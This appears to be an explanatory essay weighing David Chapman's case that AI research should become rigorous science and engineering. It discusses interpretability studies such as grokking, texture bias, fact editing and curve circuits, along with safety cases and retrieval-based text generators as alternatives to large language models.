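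Ali Rahimi, then at Google, had started a public argument about this in December 2017. He and Ben Recht had won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper that had stood the test of time. Synced (2017) reports that Rahimi said in his talk, "Machine learning has become alchemy." Alchemists also made useful discoveries, and *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that machine learning was similarly accumulating tricks that worked well but that hardly anyone understood.

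Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he agrees that understanding is good but says inventing new methods and tricks is also an important goal. He argues that working devices have almost always come before the theory. Steam engines, for example, had been pumping water out of mines for about a century when, in 1824, Sadi Carnot published the analysis that led to thermodynamics.

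LeCun is right about the order. Chapman could accept that, since he writes in the 2018 essay that nobody really knows what a neural network is until they have programmed backpropagation themselves and puzzled over the results. But steam boilers exploded and killed people, and their history supports neither man completely. Engineers made boilers safer with pressure tests, safety valves and regular inspections, much of which required careful measurement more than deep theory. This worked because a boiler has only a few important quantities to measure, such as pressure and the thickness of the metal. A chatbot can receive more inputs than anyone could try, and a good result on one is weak evidence about another that looks similar. Chapman's demand for understanding is most convincing for systems like this, where testing can't cover enough cases.

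According to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed modest remedies: evaluating an algorithm part by part, deleting the parts one at a time to see whether the whole still works, and running basic sanity tests on the results. Rahimi thought AI had become too important to society for researchers to do any less.

### What Chapman wants people to do

Chapman's requests to researchers are the most detailed. Across the essay and the companion, he asks them to:

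- state hypotheses and test them with controls, varying both the program and the task
- compare their system with entirely different designs, and try it on entirely different tasks
- adopt better norms, learning from psychology's reforms
- stay in contact with the real problem instead of replacing it with a convenient mathematical one
- work out how a promising new method behaves under realistic conditions before urging others to use it
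- make sure demonstrations don't imply more than the research supports
- investigate what networks compute at run time

Chapman calls the scientific and engineering investigations he wants "neglected", so somebody would have to start funding them. In the main book, as Fluidity summarizes it, he says that most of the money for AI research now comes from the advertising industry, which may mainly want to improve its image. His plan is to remove that motive by creating bad publicity for AI.

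Of Chapman's requests, the one for enforcement concerns regulators most directly. He says that "enforcing engineering norms on the field could lead to considerably safer systems". This is hard to reconcile with another chapter of the main book, in which he wants existing AI systems shut down and dismisses hopes of making them safe. He may mean that current systems should be shut down and that the norms should govern whatever replaces them. A regulator who followed only the advice on engineering would adopt a much milder policy than a shutdown.

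### Can AI become science and engineering?

In 2018 Chapman asked whether AI could become "something respectable—science or engineering", and answered that it didn't seem possible. But in "Gradient Dissent" he tells researchers to do AI as science and engineering.

His reason in 2018 was that AI research mostly resembles design. A designer starts from a vague problem rather than an engineer's clear specification, builds rough prototypes, and often changes the problem along the way. Translating Mandarin is this kind of problem, because there is no best translation and nobody can fully specify what makes one good. Researchers trained in mathematics or physics tend to escape the vagueness too early. For example, they replace learning with fitting a function to data, still call it learning, and then mistake progress on function fitting for progress on learning.

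Most of the answer is also in the essay, which treats design as coming before engineering. Chapman describes how the designer Philippe Starck came up with a squid-shaped lemon squeezer while squeezing lemon over a dish of calamari. The engineering questions came later, such as whether people could afford the squeezer and clean it. The companion is about systems that are long past the design stage. Chapman doesn't seem to think he has changed his mind, since the companion's chapter on science refers readers back to the essay. He had also been moving toward science for a long time, and says in a footnote that his main change of opinion since his thesis is to put more weight on scientific truth.

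Chapman now leaves less to judgment. In 2018 he thought researchers could and should disagree about how to weigh the six standards, but enforcement requires somebody to choose. The vagueness remains, because nobody can write a complete specification for a chatbot that answers any question, so nobody can enforce one. Regulators could still enforce partial specifications, such as that a hospital's chatbot must never show one patient's records to another.

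### Proofs and safety cases

Ordinary software can meet strict engineering norms. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The program has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. The project passes all three parts of Chapman's test because the method is well understood, the specification is precise, and the result comes with stated assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly.

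Engineers can also put software of this kind around a network. The hospital could place a small program between its chatbot and its database to release only the records of the patient who has logged in. A chatbot that had never received the other patients' records, in training or afterwards, couldn't reveal them. It could still give the patient bad advice, even if the small program were proved correct.

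When a complete proof of safety isn't possible, some industries rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began to require them for offshore oil platforms after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument and a regulator examines it, so the public doesn't have to show that the platform is dangerous.

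AI developers and researchers are interested in safety cases, which come close to the norms Chapman wants. But a safety case is only as good as its evidence, and for a neural network much of that evidence comes from testing its behavior. A developer can also argue that a model isn't capable enough to do great harm, but that argument gets weaker as models become more capable.

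## Can neural networks be understood, and could better-understood methods replace them?

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), a paper on Chapman's reading list, Zachary Lipton complains that researchers often call a network "interpretable" without agreeing on what the word means. Chapman wants understanding that is specifically run-time, task-relevant and algorithmic, and each adjective excludes something researchers already have. A graph of how quickly the error fell in training doesn't cover run time. Knowing that most of a network's weights are close to zero does tell us something about the network at run time, but it doesn't help explain how the network recognizes cats. A score on cat photographs is relevant to the task, but it doesn't show the steps that lead to the network's answers.

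Chapman thinks this kind of understanding matters most for safety, and his Meaningness essay suggests why. He doubted the 2018 demonstrations mainly because of his guesses about how the systems did their tasks, and so how they would perform on tasks that only looked similar. Someone who knows that a network identifies cows by the grass behind them can predict that it will struggle with a cow on a beach, while testing reveals the fault only if somebody thinks to try a beach.

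Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, agrees that AI companies don't understand how their creations work. A preprint that kripken cites, by Olivia Guest, Nancy Abigail Nuñez Hernández and Mark Blokpoel, rejects such talk, and its title calls "mysterianism about known mechanism" a form of mysticism. That is a fair complaint about talk of "digital minds" that nobody can understand, but it doesn't explain what in an image leads a network to identify a cow.

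### Addition on a clock face

One of the most complete successes so far in understanding a neural network involves a tiny one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which Fluidity lists among the sources for Chapman's chapter on engineering, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

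The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got those right but failed on the rest. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%, an effect called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the trained network does. Imagine a clock face with 113 marks. Move the hand 100 marks and then 50 more, and it passes the top and stops at 37. The network stores each number as the sine and cosine of an angle, which amounts to storing the position of the hand. It then combines the two angles, x and y, using identities from school trigonometry:

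cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The network calculates cos(x + y − z) for each possible answer, where z is that answer's angle. For the right answer, x + y − z is zero, so the cosine reaches its maximum of 1 and that answer gets the top score.

With a single clock, the correct answer, 37, would score only slightly higher than the wrong answer 38, which is one mark away, or about 3.2 degrees, and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five clocks, on which adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 marks. The table gives the scores for 100 + 50 if all five clocks count equally, although in the real network some count more than others.

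| Possible answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

On the first clock, 45 almost ties with 37 because eight moves of 14 marks make 112, one mark short of a full turn. The other clocks separate the two numbers more clearly.

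The researchers checked their account in several ways, because the pattern of waves in the weights could have been a by-product of something else. A formula built from the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, it could no longer add, and when they removed the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. Chapman finds that most AI papers lack this kind of control experiment.

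The result also explained the network's abrupt improvement during training. The trigonometric method had been growing steadily long before then, and the improvement came as the network lost its memorized answers. The researchers had to understand run time before they could make sense of training time, which fits Chapman's ranking of the two better than the toy example with two weights did.

A programmer can replace the network with one line of code that adds modulo 113 perfectly, but programmers already knew how to write that line before the network was trained. People use networks mostly for tasks that nobody can define so exactly.

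Results on large models are much less complete. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network roughly estimates the sum while another works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. This differs from what the researchers traced, so a model's description of its algorithm can't replace examining the network. The researchers' method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

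### Shapes, textures and small patches

Chapman's main example of successful understanding is the image classifier. He first suggested publicly in February 2016 that these networks were probably using color and texture in ways that "cheat". A 2015 blog post had shown classifiers mistaking a leopard-print sofa for a big cat.

Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with the shape of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed the images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Then they took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and counted how many matched the shape.

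| | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 81.4% | 18.6% |

For the last row, the researchers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in randomly chosen styles, which made texture useless as a clue. The design of the network stayed the same.

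Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge went further in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). They built a classifier that looks at patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the image. It scores how strongly each patch suggests each of 1,000 categories, then adds up the scores, ignoring where the patches were. Even so, the right category was among its top five guesses 87.6% of the time, against about 93% for ResNet-50. Researchers can also easily see which patches decided an answer. The classifier often recognized a tench, a freshwater fish, by human fingers, because anglers like to be photographed holding up their catch.

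Chapman cites both papers, and they fit his conclusion that image classifiers rely on a vast number of simple, shallow patterns. The second is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that a network could do most of the job this way, not that ordinary networks do. Brendel and Bethge compared their classifier with ordinary networks and found that VGG-16 behaved much like it, but that deeper networks resembled it less. Another paper on Chapman's list, *Zoom In* (2020) by Chris Olah and colleagues, describes part of a network that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below, which a classifier that ignores position couldn't do.

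Later tests have given less support to the texture explanation. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023), which is on Chapman's own list, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues report that a very large network chose shape 87% of the time. Tom Burgert and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the original test, which forces a network to choose between two conflicting clues, doesn't measure how much it relies on either. They removed shape, texture or color from images one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell. The older networks depended mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and newer designs and training methods reduced that dependence. In *Are Vision Language Models Texture or Shape Biased and Can We Steer Them?* (2024), Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that combine vision with language, and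 moved one model's preference for shape between 49% and 72% just by rewording the prompt.

Chapman's phrase "simple, shallow patterns" is easier to defend against this than the word "texture", because a small piece of outline is still a simple pattern. He also limits his conclusion to "these systems, at least". But the retrained ResNet-50 is a problem for his larger argument, because researchers discovered what the network was doing, disliked it, and changed it with different training data and more backpropagation.

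### Editing a fact

If engineers understood the parts of a network, they should be able to change one on purpose. Kevin Meng and colleagues made the best-known attempt in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which is also on Chapman's engineering list. They gave a language model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every intermediate value as it produced "Seattle". Next they added random noise to the model's representation of the words "Space Needle", so that it no longer gave the right answer. They ran the noisy version repeatedly, each time restoring the original value at a single place. The model tended to give the right answer again when they restored values in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.

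Meng and colleagues concluded that those layers look up facts, and they worked out how to replace a chosen fact by slightly changing the weights of one layer. After one such edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

The edit worked, but perhaps not for the reason given. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Peter Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that where this method located a fact barely predicted which layer was best to edit. Edits also tend to be too narrow. A model edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also put it in Italy, but *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Roi Cohen and colleagues, 2023) showed that existing methods often missed such consequences. Fact editing is probably still closer to the trial and error that Chapman dislikes than to engineering.

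A less delicate way to update a model is to keep new information in a separate store and leave the model's own weights alone. *Language models grew more reliable and less biased in 2022* reports that SERAC, a system from Stanford and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, does this. A separate store is also the main idea behind the text generators Chapman prefers.

### Neurons with one job, or several

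Some neurons in image classifiers have one clear function. *Curve Circuits* (2021), by Nick Cammarata and colleagues, which is on Chapman's engineering list, examines neurons that detect curves, each responding most strongly to a particular orientation. The researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds these detectors out of simpler ones. They then set the weights of new curve detectors by hand, without training, and these behaved much like the originals. This is a small version of Chapman's plan to find out what a network does and then do the same thing without backpropagation.

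Other neurons are harder to label. *Zoom In* describes one, in the same classifier, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A network seems to need more concepts than it has neurons, so many researchers think that a neuron often has to represent several unrelated concepts. To separate the concepts, they train a second network on the activity of the first. This remedy is slightly awkward from Chapman's point of view, because the second network is also trained by backpropagation.

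The curve detectors support Chapman's hope that people can understand networks, and they are evidence against the claim, made by a researcher in his imaginary dialogue, that networks are too holistic to analyze. But they are a small part of one network, and knowing what each neuron responds to isn't enough for algorithmic understanding. In the modular-addition network, most neurons responded to a single frequency. That was a useful clue, but the explanation came from working out how the neurons combined to carry out the trigonometry. A list of what each neuron does in a language model would similarly leave out how the neurons work together.

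Progress of this kind also weakens the case for replacement, because the main reason to replace a network that works is that nobody can tell when it will fail. If researchers could read its algorithm, they could keep the network and fix what was wrong. How much this matters depends on how soon they can do this. Amodei thinks recent breakthroughs have put interpretability on the right track, but warns that AI as a whole is ahead of it and moving very quickly. Chapman could reasonably answer that a hospital has to decide now whether to use a chatbot, based on what researchers currently understand.

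### A different kind of text generator

Chapman says text generators such as ChatGPT are highly unreliable, hard to use effectively, unable to do many things people want, and extremely expensive to develop and run. He adds that "quite different methods could plausibly remedy all these defects".

An ordinary language model stores its ability to use English and its knowledge of the world in the same weights. Its owner can't correct a wrong date the way an editor would correct an encyclopedia, and usually can't tell which document an answer came from. Many of the systems Chapman cites separate the two by keeping a large collection of text outside the network, searching it for relevant passages, and using the network to write an answer from them.

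- REALM (2020), by Kelvin Guu and colleagues at Google, looks up passages from Wikipedia. It answered factual questions better than a model about 30 times its size.
- RETRO (2021), by Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, searches a store of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as it writes. It performed about as well as GPT-3 at predicting text, with 25 times fewer weights.
- *Copy Is All You Need* (2023), by Tian Lan and colleagues, describes a generator that builds its text out of phrases copied from existing documents.
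- SILO (2023), by Sewon Min and colleagues, learns only from text that is free to use and keeps copyrighted text in a separate store. A publisher who objects can have a book removed without any retraining.

SILO deals with who owns the documents, a problem that keeping them in a store makes more visible. Chapman's list includes *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which American courts allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short extracts. It also includes a study by Abhishek Nagaraj and Imke Reimers, who found that the scanning tended to raise sales of the printed books.

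All four systems use networks trained by backpropagation to select relevant passages and to write the answer or pick the phrases. Such a generator would be cheaper and easier to check than a language model that relies on its weights alone, but it would still depend on the technology Chapman wants to replace. He ends the companion with "A Better Future, Without Backprop" (Chapman (2025)), a five-minute read that is too short to set out a design for that future. So the case for replacement rests mostly on the text-generation chapter, whose examples support a smaller role for backpropagation.

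Chapman isn't sure that better generators would be a good thing. In the main book, he judges AI to be probably a net harm, and removing its defects would also remove some of the reasons not to use it. Chirag Shah and Emily Bender raise a more specific worry in *Situating Search* (2022), which he also cites. People who search for themselves compare sources and learn which ones to trust, and they lose that when a machine gives them a finished answer, even a correct one. Chapman is more comfortable with narrow systems built for particular technical tasks, which he calls probably feasible, useful and safe, according to Fluidity's summary of the main book.

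### What companies built instead

The industry has since adopted much of this. In spring 2022 AI21 Labs launched Jurassic-X, which connected a language model to a calculator and a system for querying Wikipedia. By 2026 the leading chatbots routinely search the web, run programs and read a user's files. But companies mostly attached these tools to ever larger models, although RETRO's results might have suggested using a store of documents to keep the model small.

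The tools fix some defects better than others. A calculator gives exact sums, provided the model enters the right numbers. Looking up documents helps less than one might expect. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research products that retrieve real cases and statutes. These products still gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17% and 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. They are old by now, but retrieval and reporting can each still fail. If a system finds the right passage 95% of the time and reports it faithfully 95% of the time, only about 90% of its answers are sound. A reader can at least open the passage and check it, which is an advantage over a model that answers from its weights.

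Chapman's list also includes the strongest argument against him, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Sutton reviews 70 years of AI research and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped for a while, but general methods that used more computing power eventually worked better. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* makes a related case for ever larger neural networks.

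Sutton's lesson counts against any plan to write intelligence by hand. Chapman cites John McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), which proposed giving a computer everyday knowledge as logical statements from which it could draw conclusions. Douglas Lenat began the most determined attempt at this, Cyc, in 1984. His team spent decades entering such statements, and language models overtook Cyc within a few years. Conjecture's *A roadmap for cognitive software and a humanist future of AI* is a newer proposal in a similar spirit. The company complains that developers "grow" AI from data instead of writing it, and wants to treat AI as a software problem. Sutton would presumably question whether this approach could keep up with competitors who buy ten times as many chips.

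This objection applies less to retrieval. The store is made of ordinary text, so nobody has to write the knowledge in by hand, and RETRO's predictions kept improving as its store grew. Sutton argues against methods that stop improving with more computing, and his argument allows knowledge to be stored outside the weights. But it counts heavily against giving up learned networks altogether. The systems on Chapman's list do well because they combine a searchable store with a trained network, and none of them shows that the store would be much use without one.
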